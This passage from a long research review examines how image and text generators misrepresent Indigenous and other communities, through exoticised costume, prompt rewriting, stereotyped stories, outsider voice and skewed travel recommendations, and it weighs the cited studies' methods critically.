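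Backgrounds also affect the score. In the paper's illustration, two pictures that differ only in background score 0.91, and two that differ in both clothes and background score 0.37. One pair of each kind can't show how much the background usually affects the score. If the American pictures are set in a studio, a kitchen and a golf course while the others all have the same trees behind them, the gap will widen even if the clothes stay the same.

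CLIP is also an awkward choice for measuring similarity, because Stable Diffusion uses part of CLIP to read its prompts. Ghosh and colleagues find this reassuring, since the measure then adds no bias that the generator doesn't already have. But CLIP could also miss the generator's weaknesses because it shares them. If CLIP learned little about Papua New Guinea except face paint, it might place all pictures of the country close together and miss an apron that any person would notice. Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *CuRe*, warn of a related problem they call generative entanglement, in which a scoring model overrates a generator because the two learned from the same data. They also tested how well similarity scores agree with people, using generated pictures of 300 cultural items, such as dishes and garments. Three people from each item's country rated how closely the pictures resembled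 real photographs. The rank correlation between the scores and the ratings, which is 1 when both put the pictures in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated, reached only about 0.5, even with newer image encoders than CLIP.

The paper is inconsistent about how many images were generated and what they showed. The main text gives 25 images per prompt, but an appendix describes two runs for each of 480 prompts, or 960 images. By the appendix's count, each combination of country and activity would have six images (two each for "person", "man" and "woman"), so the scores for single activities could be quite noisy. The introduction mentions feathered headgear in pictures of Papua New Guineans, but according to the results section, the researchers saw none.

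Ghosh and colleagues interpreted the pictures themselves. They say they all grew up in India, so they have first-hand knowledge of the Indian cases but not the Egyptian or Aboriginal ones. *Back to the Communities* (2025) reached similar conclusions, at least about clothes. Its participants, from Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Uganda, found the outfits overly patterned and out of date. It seems safe to say that the model Ghosh and colleagues studied repeated costumes where they didn't belong. The size of the differences between countries is less certain than figures given to two decimal places suggest.

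### Newer models

The Stable Diffusion version in the study, SDXL, and DALL-E 3 both date from 2023. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (Alsudais, 2025) comes closest to repeating the study on a later model. Alsudais began with DALL-E 3 and later added Google's Gemini 3 Pro. He generated one picture per model for each of 206 nationalities and five activities (cooking, jogging, playing soccer, working on a laptop and drinking coffee), 2,060 in total. He labelled the clothes by hand, which avoids the trouble with similarity scores. People wore traditional dress in 28.4 per cent of the pictures, most disproportionately in those for the Middle East, North Africa and sub-Saharan Africa.

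Traditional dress can be accurate. Many men in a Riyadh coffee shop wear a thobe, the long white robe, and Alsudais's first label covered any outfit that looked traditional for the wider region, even on a spectator at a soccer match. His second label is better evidence of exoticism because it marks clothes that nobody would choose for jogging or soccer, and its results varied by region in a similar way. The 28.4 per cent figure combines both models, so it doesn't show whether the newer one does better.

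*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) examines DALL-E 3 and two later systems, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. The data for the later two are from March and April 2026. In these products, a language model rewrites and expands the user's prompt before it reaches the image model, usually without showing the user the rewritten version. The researchers wrote 280 prompts about everyday matters, such as "a living room", and submitted each for 31 combinations of language and place. The rewriting typically added words such as "pyramid", "sphinx" and "pharaonic" for Egypt, and "sombrero", "mariachi" and "cactus" for Mexico.

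To see whether such words appeared regardless of topic, Urman and colleagues took the ten most distinctive added words for each place and measured the share of prompts that received at least one of them. Their flattening score averages this share with the share of all added vocabulary that is distinctive to the place. Switzerland and the Nordic contexts scored highest, with "alpine", "chalet" or "snow" appearing in 77 to 96 per cent of prompts. Colonial history probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because Switzerland was never colonised. The pattern looks more like what happens to any place that outsiders know mainly from holidays. Equal flattening may not do equal harm, since a chalet in every picture doesn't suggest that the Swiss are backward.

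More recent models also stereotype people, although the evidence is about social stereotypes in general. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) found that GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2 tend to stereotype people more in comics than in photographs. For Nano Banana 2 with English prompts, the difference was 27.5 percentage points. SDXL's bias score was close to zero in the same test, largely because it follows instructions too poorly to draw the scene, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a fair picture.

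None of these later studies focuses on Indigenous peoples, so it is unclear whether an Indigenous American who asks a late-2026 model for a cap still gets feathers. Testing a few dozen prompts could largely answer the question.

### Houses, valleys and human zoos

Some studies have compared prompts about specific peoples and periods without using a similarity score. In May 2024, Tama Leaver and Suzanne Srdarov of Curtin University in Perth gave 55 prompts about Australia to five image generators and collected about 700 pictures. For "an Australian's house", Meta's generator produced a suburban brick home with a lawn and a pool. For "an Aboriginal Australian's house", it produced a grass-roofed hut on red dirt, with Aboriginal-style designs on the walls and a fire pit in front. Most Aboriginal Australians live in towns and cities. When the researchers tried the two prompts again in August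 2025, using ChatGPT, they got a red-brick suburban house for the first and a hut in the outback for the second. A single picture per prompt is little evidence of how often this happens, but the contrast is hard to attribute to chance when it recurs.

In *Historical images made with AI recycle colonial stereotypes and bias*, Olli Hellmann (2025) of the University of Waikato describes using OpenAI's Sora to make still images of New Zealand's past. The prompt "New Zealand in the 1700s" produced a forested valley in golden light, with a few Māori figures as decoration but no gardens and no pā, the fortified villages that Māori built. Hellmann compares the picture to nineteenth-century colonial paintings, which showed the land as empty and so free to take. The prompt "A Māori in the 1860s" produced a sepia studio portrait of a dignified man in a cloak, although that was a decade of war over land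 and government.

The valley image is better evidence because it leaves out things that should be there. The portrait may simply reflect how the model draws the 1860s. Cameras were slow, much of the photography of the time took place in studios, and the prompt "a Scotsman in the 1860s" might well produce a sepia image too. Hellmann thinks it highly likely that the training data includes digitised archives and museum collections, but says the precise sources are unknown.

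A third study used an image generator to describe pictures instead of making them. For *‘We can see a savage’* (2025), Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues, based in Oxford, Antwerp and elsewhere, collected photographs of the "human zoos" that Virk describes. In July 2024 they uploaded 134 photographs to Midjourney version 6, whose moderation filter rejected 34. They collected 3,839 captions for the other 100, but calculated their percentages from 2,000 of these, 20 per photograph. They used the rest to look for further themes.

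| Theme | Share of 2,000 captions | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural erasure | 54.5% | Naming the wrong people, calling their clothes rags, or presenting the exhibition as a happy occasion |
| Essentialism | 41.6% | Catch-all words such as "tribal" or "African", or stereotypical objects that weren't in the picture |
| Othering | 28.4% | Words such as "savages", "exotic" or "mysterious" |
| Infantilization | 26.8% | Calling adults children, or describing captives as playing |
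| Dehumanization | 11.1% | Describing people as animals or objects |

About one caption in ten combined at least three of these. Some mistakes are bizarre, such as Inuit people dancing with hula hoops, and others are vile. One caption described a photograph of a white crowd feeding a Congolese girl over a fence at the 1958 Brussels World's Fair as a scene of inclusion.

The figures show that a commercial product often wrote such captions, but they are much weaker evidence of where the captions came from. Alenichev and colleagues deliberately chose photographs that are common online, so the model's training data may well have included them together with their old descriptions. But they had no access to that data and "can only speculate" about the path from colonial texts to the captions. The captions could also reflect the pictures themselves, because the organisers of human zoos staged the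 scenes to look primitive. A model trained without colonial texts might still write "tribal" under a picture of a fake village full of spears. Comparing captions for well-known photographs with captions for ones that have never been online would help to separate the two explanations, and so would testing pictures of the same peoples away from the exhibitions.

The vocabulary may also have a more recent source. The captions contain stray text, such as "in the style of" and Midjourney's aspect-ratio code, which suggests that the model learned partly from prompts people had typed to make images. Words like "exotic", "dreamy" and "mystic village" would fit in such prompts. If so, some of the vocabulary comes from users in the 2020s, who may have picked it up from older sources.

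The percentages also depend on the judgement of the one researcher who coded the captions. The scheme counts "African" and "traditional" as essentialism, like "savage". It also counts a caption as erasure if it fails to recognise coercion, which a person who saw only the photograph might miss too. Without captions for another set of historical pictures, it is impossible to say how far 54.5 per cent is above the normal rate of error.

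### Where the costume comes from

Skewed training photographs are the most obvious possible cause. Rege and colleagues cite earlier work on one large photo collection, in which tourists had taken about 47 per cent of the pictures from underrepresented countries. This fits the hypothesis that models learn what places look like from visitors' photographs. A proper test would require training the same model twice, once on tourists' photographs and once on residents', and none of these studies did that.

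Captions could produce the same result even if the photographs were balanced. Imagine 10,000 pictures of Indigenous Americans. In 900 of them, people wear ceremonial dress, and all 900 captions include the word "Indigenous". In the other 9,100, people wear ordinary clothes, and only 100 captions include the word, because the rest are descriptions such as "nurse" or "my sister's graduation". Ceremonial dress appears in 9 per cent of all the pictures but in 90 per cent of those with "Indigenous" in the caption. A model trained on these captions will tend to generate ceremonial dress when a prompt includes the word.

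Some evidence supports this account. When Ghosh and colleagues added only the word "Indigenous" to a prompt, the clothes and setting in the images changed, so the word works as a cue, though why it does is still a guess. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that when two recent models were given neutral prompts, an automatic classifier labelled more than 96 per cent of the people they drew as white. This fits the account, since a prompt that mentions no group will tend to produce white people if captions rarely mention that someone is white. The language of a prompt can also be a cue. *SoS* (2026) reports that saris kept appearing in pictures from Hindi prompts, including those from the model least prone to such associations.

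CLIP may reinforce the link between a country's name and traditional dress. Alsudais had CLIP and two other models score how well pictures matched their prompts, and pictures with traditional dress scored higher when the prompt named the country. When he removed the country's name, the advantage shrank or reversed. LAION, the non-profit that compiled the pictures used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion, used CLIP to discard pictures that didn't seem to match their captions. An accurately captioned photograph of an Indigenous woman in a suit may therefore have been less likely to be kept than one of her in traditional dress. None of these studies tested whether this happened.

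Prompt rewriting is the best-tested cause. Urman and colleagues gave the original and rewritten prompts to two image models that don't rewrite prompts, so only the wording differed. The rewritten prompts added kangaroos and the outback to images of Australia, cobblestones and pubs to those of Britain, and marigolds and the Taj Mahal to those of India. The main test covered only those three countries and the United States, with a smaller check on Switzerland, so it doesn't directly show the effect for Egypt or Mexico. Alsudais found a matching pattern for DALL-E 3, whose rewriting had inserted the word "traditional" in 50.3 per cent of the cases where people wore traditional dress and 16.6 per cent of the others.

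Prompt rewriting can't be the whole explanation. In the same test, the images for India also showed bindis and dhotis when the original prompts were used. Ghosh and colleagues ran SDXL directly, with no language model rewriting the prompts, so the sombreros and face paint in their Stable Diffusion pictures must come from the image model itself. Their DALL-E 3 examples could have come from either the rewriting or the image model.

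The remaining explanation is training for visual appeal. Image generators beautify people even when the prompt doesn't mention looks. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, tested 27 generators with such prompts. For all 23 generators with enough rated pictures, human raters found the faces more attractive than photographs of real people. Automatic measures suggested that Midjourney's faces moved closer to ordinary photographs between versions 6 and 8, but human raters saw the gap grow, which is another reason not to trust a single automatic score. Alvero and colleagues couldn't isolate the cause because each release changes the data, the filtering and the preference training at once.

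It isn't clear whether a program that selects attractive pictures also favors pictures of people in costume. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) tested the program that LAION used for this purpose on works from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Researchers commonly treat a score of 6.5 as the threshold for high quality, and none of the 6,191 works from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania reached even 6. But only 7 of 30,011 Greek and Roman works reached 6 either, so the program may score paintings and photographs higher than objects. Among web pictures, those with captions that mention African or Asian people were more likely to get top scores than those with captions that mention Europeans. A filter like this could remove a people's art and keep glamorous portraits of them, but Taylor and colleagues tested only the filter, not the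 pictures generated by models trained on its selections. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026), which audits the same program and three reward models, attributes their preferences to image fidelity rather than the group in the picture.

It seems clear that an image generator can become much more popular with the public without satisfying insiders much more. According to Rege and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 3.5 would beat version 1.5 in public votes about 93 per cent of the time. But when people from the countries concerned rated how likely they were to find such a picture at home, they gave version 3.5 a score of 2.99 out of 5 and version 1.5 a score of 2.72. To test whether training for appeal adds costumes, a developer could run the cap prompts on one model just before and just after its preference training and compare the number of feathers in the images.

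## Why text models misdescribe communities they know facts about

Researchers can ask a language model direct questions about a community and compare its answers with the stories and descriptions it writes. In this research, a model "knows" a fact if it answers a direct question about it correctly. Stable Diffusion can't answer questions about what Indigenous Americans usually wear to work, so it is hard to tell whether the feathers in its pictures of them come from a lack of information. If poor portrayals came only from missing facts, more training text about a community would fix them.

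### Stories about readers' own home towns

In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) first showed stories to 24 people at an Indian academic institution to find out what kinds of mistakes to look for. GPT-4 had written the stories in English about weddings, festivals, childhood and daily life in the readers' own regions. Nine readers discussed the stories in groups of three, and the other 15 worked alone. The researchers sorted the readers' objections into seven categories.

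| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | Wrong objects, rituals or beliefs | Stalls near the Golden Temple in Amritsar sell chicken, which would offend worshippers |
| Unlikely scenario | Events that are possible but improbable | All of Pune buzzes with excitement over one wedding |
| Cliché | Stereotypes and romantic tropes | A South Indian household wakes to filter coffee, though many people there prefer tea |
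| Oversimplification | A generic label for something specific | The decorations at a Kolkata wedding are "rangoli" instead of alpana |
| Factual error | Wrong geography, history or dates | A character in Guntur visits a market that doesn't exist |
| Linguistic error | Wrong spelling, grammar or words | The word for an uncle by marriage appears as "aunt" |
| Logical error | Events that contradict each other or make no sense | The priest at a Hindu temple is called Father Thomas |

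The paper calls all seven "misrepresentations", but the last two cover many mistakes that have little to do with how outsiders see a community. Some logical errors take local knowledge to spot, such as a conductor selling tickets on a school bus. Others would be mistakes in any country, like the guidelines' example of a man who wakes before his alarm and thinks he has overslept. Insiders' objections are also open to dispute. One reader rejected a camel ride into the desert beyond Jodhpur because the city has no desert at its edge, although tourist guides often call Jodhpur the gateway to the Thar Desert.

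The main study used six models from late 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Bhagat and colleagues hired 108 people from 71 cities, towns and villages. Each person read five stories of about 1,000 words set in a place they knew well and marked phrases that seemed wrong. Some stories were in English and others were in one of 13 Indian languages. The readers marked at least one phrase in 88 per cent of the 540 stories, and the average story had 5.4 marks.

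The 88 per cent is less damning than it sounds, because one mark in 1,000 words was enough and the guidelines told readers to mark anything awkward, out of place or clichéd as well as anything wrong. Only one person read each story, so it is unclear how often a second reader would have agreed. The study also had no human-written stories for comparison. A novelist from Delhi writing about a small town in Manipur might also collect five marks, and so might a local author who mentions jasmine too often.

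The prompts also encouraged stories about tradition. In one, a tourist learns a family's unfamiliar customs, and in another a young person is torn between a traditional value and a personal wish. Many of the stories were bound to focus on custom, so they don't test whether a model adds a costume when nobody asked for one, which the cap prompts tested for pictures.

In the study, stories in Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil had 56 per cent more marks than English ones, and stories in nine languages with less text online, such as Odia and Sindhi, had about four times as many. Linguistic errors rose the most. Cultural inaccuracies fell from 0.8 per story in English to 0.7 in the first group and 0.4 in the second, apparently because the stories mentioned fewer local foods, clothes and customs. Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people had about one more mark than those set in cities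 of over a million, with the main increases in cultural and factual mistakes.

A model can also avoid mistakes by leaving the culture out. Llama 3.3's stories had the fewest marked mistakes but also the fewest cultural items, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's had slightly more mistakes and nearly twice as many items. Counting only mistakes would rank Llama first, even though readers found Gemini's stories more relatable, rating them 4.1 out of 5 against 3.3 for Llama's.

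### The same mistakes as questions

Bhagat and colleagues then turned the marked phrases into questions. One story included pakhala, a dish of fermented rice, in a wedding feast in the state of Odisha. The matching question asked which of three Odia dishes people don't usually serve at weddings. GPT-4.1 drafted the questions, and people with local knowledge checked and corrected them, leaving 1,683. On average, the six models answered 76.9 per cent correctly in English and 59.8 per cent in the Indian languages.

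| Model | Marks per story | Cultural items per story | Share of items misdescribed | Correct answers, English | Correct answers, Indian languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87.1 | 4.5% | 86.3% | 74.1% |
| Llama 3.3 | 3.5 | 45.7 | 8.6% | 82.2% | 66.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 75.9 | 8.3% | 79.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 5.2 | 73.5 | 7.1% | 72.0% | 58.1% |
| Qwen 3 | 6.5 | 62.0 | 10.9% | 72.2% | 57.6% |
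| Aya | 7.8 | 69.6 | 11.4% | 69.4% | 41.0% |

These scores include questions about other models' mistakes. When each model answered only questions from its own stories, the averages hardly changed, at about 76 per cent in English and 60 per cent in the Indian languages. So in English, a model could usually give the right answer about something it had got wrong in a story. Missing knowledge explains more of the mistakes in the Indian languages, especially for Aya, which correctly answered only 36.5 per cent of the questions from its own stories in those languages.

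The questions measure knowledge imperfectly. A model can guess the answers to true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, which make up 43 per cent of the English set and 28 per cent of the rest, so the format accounts for part of the gap between languages. The scoring of other questions may be too harsh, because pairs of checkers agreed only 68.5 per cent of the time on whether a question had a single right answer.

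A question can also help the model by raising the point that the story overlooked. Asking which dish doesn't belong at a wedding directs the model's attention to weddings. When the model writes the feast, the words "Odia cuisine" make pakhala a likely continuation whatever the occasion, and what the model learned about weddings may have too little influence to prevent it. Bhagat and colleagues didn't test this, but it would explain why the same model gives right answers and writes wrong stories.

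### Peoples who live across a border

Marking phrases works less well for framing, since a text like the second description of Ilvara contains no false sentence to mark. Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Knowing Is Not Telling*, scored whole answers instead. They studied nine peoples who live both in south-western China and in neighbouring countries such as Myanmar, Laos and Thailand. One is the Hani, whose relatives across the border are called Akha. All nine are among the 56 ethnic groups that the Chinese government officially recognises. The paper uses "identity ossification" to mean a model's tendency to describe such a people as a minority of a single country unless told otherwise.

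For each people, the lead author compiled a reference card from published research, and others with community ties or regional expertise reviewed it. The team then wrote 11 open prompts, such as "Describe the history of the Dai people", and matched each with a yes-or-no question about the same cross-border tie. Each model received the two separately, so the question couldn't serve as a hint. Nine peoples, 11 prompts, two models (GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2) and two languages (English and Chinese) gave 396 open answers.

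A Claude model gave each answer one to three points on each of four criteria, for a total between 4 and 12. The criteria were how fully the answer described ties across the border, whether it accepted that identity can be fluid, whether it treated the cultures on both sides as related, and whether it was mainly about the people or a state. One Chinese answer described the Wa at length without mentioning Wa State in Myanmar, and scored 4. As a check, nine people with ties to the communities also scored 144 of the answers. Their agreement with the model was 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement.

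A second Claude model looked for five patterns of single-nation framing and found at least one in 32.8 per cent of the answers. The rate was 10.1 per cent for GPT-5.1 in English and 62.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 in Chinese. In a mild case, an answer about the De'ang mentioned Myanmar only as an afterthought, introduced by "in addition". In a much worse one, the prompt asked whether someone can be both Chinese Jingpo and Wunpawng, a name that Kachin people use for themselves. DeepSeek replied with a passage about China's family of ethnic groups under Communist Party leadership and did not answer the question.

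### Right answer, wrong account

The gap is clearest in the Hani case. A model answered yes when asked directly whether the Hani of China and the Akha of Thailand share the same culture, but denied any connection across the border in its response to a separate open prompt about that culture.

To see whether this was typical, Sun and colleagues compared the 316 open answers for which the model got the matching question right with the 80 for which it got the question wrong. The first group averaged 8.50 and the second 8.35. If knowing the fact led to a fairer account, the first group should have scored clearly higher. But the comparison is fairly imprecise. The reported p-value of 0.696 implies a margin of error of roughly three quarters of a point either way, so knowing the fact could still raise the score by up to about 0.9 points.

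The paper's other figures are more direct evidence. The patterns appeared in 130 answers, but models failed the matching question only 80 times, so at least 50 of the 130 must have been paired with a correct yes-or-no answer. For DeepSeek-V3.2 in Chinese, the same subtraction gives at least 30 out of 62. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky, since DeepSeek gave the same reply three times running to only 71.7 per cent of the Chinese questions. The questions also asked about documented ties, so the right answer was probably yes in most cases, and a model inclined to say yes would have passed without knowing much.

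Single-nation framing may not always be a fault, however. The Chinese name for the Dai, *Daizu*, is also the name of the official category, so someone who asks in Chinese what the *Daizu* are may well want to hear first that they are an ethnic group in China. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese has a ready-made national category for the model to use. They also give higher scores to answers that treat fluid identity as legitimate, a view some Dai may not share. These objections apply to the simple question "What are the Dai people?", but they don't justify denying that the Hani and the Akha are related.

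The researchers repeated the test on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-4.1 scoring the answers. Across 591 answers, the average score was 8.45 when the model had got the matching question right and 8.79 when it hadn't. The difference was again not significant. Chinese prompts produced more single-nation framing than English ones in all three models. Only Qwen, the one Chinese model of the three, replaced answers with state policy language, which only DeepSeek had done in the first round. All five models failed a question about G'ui Sha, the Lahu creator deity, in both languages. This may be a real gap in knowledge, but an error in the reference card would produce the same result.

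### Where the gap might come from

The Indian stories and the border study show in different ways that knowing the facts isn't enough to produce a fair portrayal. Neither can show where in training the gap arises, because the researchers tested only finished models. The pre-training text may describe the Hani mainly through official categories, or raters may later have preferred the familiar account. As with the cap prompts, comparing models before and after the training on ratings would help to separate these explanations.

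Text models also misdescribe communities when they invent characters, not only when they state facts about particular peoples. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) collected about 650,000 short stories from 23 models in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character, such as religion or income, and the researchers looked for other traits that the model added at least twice as often as usual. They asked 247 people in Britain which of these links reinforce a harmful stereotype. Every model produced between 20 and 45 harmful links, such as the one between being Jewish and working in finance, which appeared in 12 of the 23 models.

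Recent models answer almost every question correctly on BBQ, a standard multiple-choice test of social bias, but they still wrote such stories. They could also recognise much of the harm. When Le Jeune and colleagues asked the models to rate the same links, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.62 with those of the British panel. Greater capability didn't help. If anything, models with higher public ratings on Arena produced slightly more harmful links. Telling the models to avoid stereotypes did reduce the harmful links. That instruction adds no facts about anyone, so at least part of the problem must lie in what the models write by default.

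### Descriptions an outsider would write

One participant in the Indian focus groups said of the stories, "I would say the writer is not from India." In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) offer a reason that begins with pre-training, when models learn from web text that seldom identifies its author. A blind woman writing about her commute may never mention that she is blind, but a sighted journalist writing about blind commuters has to use the word. A model therefore learns what follows the word "blind" largely from sighted writers.

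To test this, the researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States and compared 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers told four models from 2023 to answer from the perspective of each group, and measured whether the models' answers were closer to those of actual group members or to those of outsiders imitating them. Using six measures on each of the four models gave 24 comparisons per question.

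When asked what it is like to belong to the group in American society, the models gave answers significantly closer to those of outsiders than to those of members in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. GPT-4, answering a question about immigration in the voice of someone with impaired vision, mentioned not being able to fully see the crowds at the border, which is probably how a sighted person imagines blindness affecting someone's politics. The models showed no such tendency when asked whether a message was offensive.

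The highest figure for the first question, 23 of 24, was for White people, so models don't use an outsider's voice only for marginalised groups. Wang and colleagues suggest that White Americans rarely mention their own race, while other people do mention it. When the prompt used a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man", the answers were often closer to those of insiders. This supports their explanation, because it is what we would expect if a person's own writing appears beside names more often than beside labels.

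None of the 16 groups was Indigenous, and what the explanation predicts for Indigenous peoples depends on the label used in the prompt. A Seminole writer may use the word "Seminole", so that name could lead a model towards insiders' writing. A general label such as "Indigenous person" probably appears more often in writing by outsiders. Comparing the two labels would test this, and might also show whether the problem comes partly from how people word their prompts.

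Wang and colleagues also found that the models made groups look more uniform than they are. They collected 100 answers for each group and question, and the models' answers varied less than people's on nearly every measure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five points on the rating scale. When asked about life as a non-binary person, models repeatedly mentioned people who ignore one's pronouns. One human participant described using both "he" and "they", a complication missing from the models' answers. *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (Lee, Montgomery and Lai, 2024) reports that models portray groups with lower social standing as more uniform than other groups, and that people have the same bias.

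The paper's explanation for the flattening, that pre-training rewards likely text, is incomplete. The usual measure of error in pre-training is cross-entropy,

−(p₁ ln q₁ + p₂ ln q₂ + …),

where each *p* is how often a continuation really occurs and each *q* is the probability the model gives it. In the earlier example, with dancing next in 60 of 100 passages and schools in 40, a model whose probabilities match these shares has an average error of 0.67. One that gives dancing 99 per cent and schools 1 per cent has an error of 1.85. Pre-training thus penalises the flatter model, and a well-trained one that picks words in proportion to its probabilities, as the models in this study did by default, should be about as varied as its training text.

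The extra sameness could come from the later training on ratings, as Wang and colleagues suspect for the GPT models, or from training text that is less varied than the people it describes. One of their four models had been trained on conversations with the moralising removed, and its answers also varied less than people's. But ChatGPT had written those conversations, so the sameness may have come from them.

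### A model told to speak as a First Nations person

In *Generative AI and Australian First Nations Representation*, an Australian team (McMaster, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of prompt as Wang and colleagues, but told a model to adopt the persona of an Australian First Nations person. They consider this instruction a problem in itself. Four researchers recorded and compared their own reactions to the texts, a method called collaborative autoethnography. They found that the texts were often superficial, generalised and culturally insensitive, and tended to merge different peoples into one. *First Nation academics' perspectives on misappropriating generative AI outputs* (Morrison, McMaster and colleagues, 2024), from an earlier stage of the project, used texts from ChatGPT 4.0 and interviews with seven First Nations academics.

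This is useful evidence of how informed readers receive such texts, but the method isn't designed to measure how often the faults occur. The readers also knew that a machine was impersonating a First Nations person, which may have made them harsher. The texts may be general partly because of the request. Australia has hundreds of distinct Indigenous peoples, and nobody speaks as a member of all of them. A model told only to be "an Australian First Nations person" has to choose one people, blend several, or ask which one the user means.

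A model's answer reflects a particular standpoint even when the prompt doesn't assign a persona. In *AI and Settler-colonial Cis-hetero Hegemony*, Bennett, Liddelow-Hunt and colleagues (2025) asked a model for the purpose of life and then told it to "Indigenise" its answer. They treat the first answer as having its own standpoint, although the question hadn't asked for one.

A more capable model could make impersonation more troubling. A vague monologue gives the reader some reason for doubt. If the monologue named a particular people, used the right kinship terms and included a convincing childhood, an outsider would have much less reason to suspect that nobody had lived it. Making a third-person description more accurate doesn't carry this risk, because the description doesn't pretend to come from experience.

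## Which places and peoples AI travel advice and destination pictures show

Most of the tests so far named a community and asked a model to portray it, but when a traveller asks where to go, the model selects which communities to mention. Such requests are fairly common. *Richer Output for Richer Countries* (Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2024) found that travel recommendations made up 1.7 per cent of the requests in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared.

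### Fifty cities in 2,500 descriptions

Qadri and colleagues, who worked at Google, ran two studies on the company's models. In the first, they gave the 2022 language model PaLM five prompts about each of 50 cities and ran each prompt ten times, producing 2,500 descriptions. Raters in India marked the themes in each description, and a theme counted if at least two of three raters marked it. "Culture" covered art, architecture, museums and language, while "economy" covered business, growth and poverty.

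Only two of the ten cities that scored highest on culture were in Africa or Asia, compared with nine of the ten that scored lowest. On economy, seven of the ten highest-scoring cities were in Africa or Asia. Qadri and colleagues think these scores reflect an old Western division between a north that has culture and a south that needs development.

The evidence is much better for culture than for the economy. About half of the 50 cities are in Africa or Asia, so ten cities picked at random would include seven or more from those continents roughly one time in ten, but nine or more less than once in 250. PaLM mentioned the economy more often, and culture less often, for African cities than for European ones, but it didn't portray Africa mainly in economic terms. Culture appeared in 21.4 per cent of its descriptions of African cities and the economy in 20.0 per cent. Mentioning the economy isn't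 necessarily negative either, since calling Lagos a commercial hub counts.

The 21.4 per cent figure is also odd because one of the five prompts asked for "a few paragraphs about the culture" of the city, so a fifth of all the descriptions answered a direct request for culture. If the raters marked all of those as mentioning culture, fewer than 2 per cent of the other African descriptions mentioned it. If they didn't, either PaLM often failed to write about an African city's culture even when asked, or the raters didn't recognise it. A breakdown by prompt would show which.

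A text about Nairobi that leaves out the city's art and architecture is closer to the opposite of exoticism, which would look more like a brochure full of "tribal" dress.

### "Which city should I visit?"

The second study used PaLM 2, a 2023 model that developers could build into their own products. Each prompt gave an interest, such as "I like art", and asked "Which city should I visit?" Running each of seven interests ten times in each of four set-ups (such as a general chatbot and an educational tutor) produced 280 answers, many of which named several cities.

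| Region | Share of answers that mention it | Different cities | Most frequent city (share of the region's mentions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Europe | 48.9% | 10 | Rome (39%) |
| Western Europe | 41.1% | 4 | Paris (94%) |
| Eastern Asia | 40.7% | 7 | Tokyo (49%) |
| Northern Europe | 27.9% | 1 | London (100%) |
| North America | 21.8% | 9 | New York (67%) |
| Southern Asia | 8.9% | 8 | Varanasi (68%) |
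| Southern Africa | 4.3% | 1 | Cape Town (100%) |
| Northern Africa | 2.9% | 5 | Marrakech (60%) |
| Australia and New Zealand | 2.9% | 1 | Sydney (100%) |

Eight regions never appeared: Central, East and West Africa, Central Asia, the Caribbean, Polynesia, Melanesia and Micronesia. The regions that did appear depended heavily on the traveler's interest. Someone who liked art might hear about Paris, London, New York and Rome, while someone who wanted a spiritual journey might hear about Varanasi, Jerusalem, Lhasa, Cusco and Ubud in Bali. South Asia came up mainly for spirituality, and African cities, when they came up at all, mainly for "authentic places".

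A region with a count of zero could still have a small true rate. If that rate were 1 per cent, there would be about a 6 per cent chance that none of 280 independent answers included the region, and these answers were not fully independent because each prompt was repeated. The question also puts small places at a disadvantage. Apia, the capital of Samoa, has about 40,000 people, and someone who would love Samoa probably isn't looking for a city.

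Fame also explains part of the pattern. Stockholm, Dublin and Copenhagen never appeared either, because every mention of Northern Europe was of London. But readers who get no advice about Dublin will still come across Ireland in films, news and novels, where most outsiders find much less about Micronesia.

Counting mentions of cities is also a weak way to measure coverage of peoples. A visitor sent to Sydney may see only the Opera House or may take an Aboriginal guide's tour of the harbour, but the study records only that the model mentioned Sydney. Its figures can show that a model leaves out a region, but not how the model portrays the Indigenous peoples of a region it recommends.

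### The same regions in 2025

PaLM 2 is several generations old, and later models may behave differently. In *Destination (Un)Known*, Andreev, Kosmas and colleagues (2025) tested the March 2025 versions of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. They invented 216 travellers who differed in country, age, gender and interest. On behalf of each traveller, they first asked for five destinations without giving an interest, then for five that suited the traveller's interest in sun and sea, cultural heritage or wildlife.

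Japan appeared in 89 per cent of ChatGPT's general lists. None of the eight regions missing from PaLM 2's answers had a country in either model's general top 20. For both models, at least half of the cities named were outside a published list of the top 100 city destinations, but the examples given, such as Reykjavik and Tuscany, are well known.

Several countries that were rare in ChatGPT's general lists became common once the traveller named an interest.

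| Country | Share of general lists | Share of lists for one interest | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 88.9% | 38.9% | Heritage |
| Italy | 29.6% | 31.9% | Heritage |
| Morocco | 18.5% | 52.8% | Heritage |
| Egypt | At most 7.9% | 36.1% | Heritage |
| Peru | At most 7.9% | 34.7% | Heritage |
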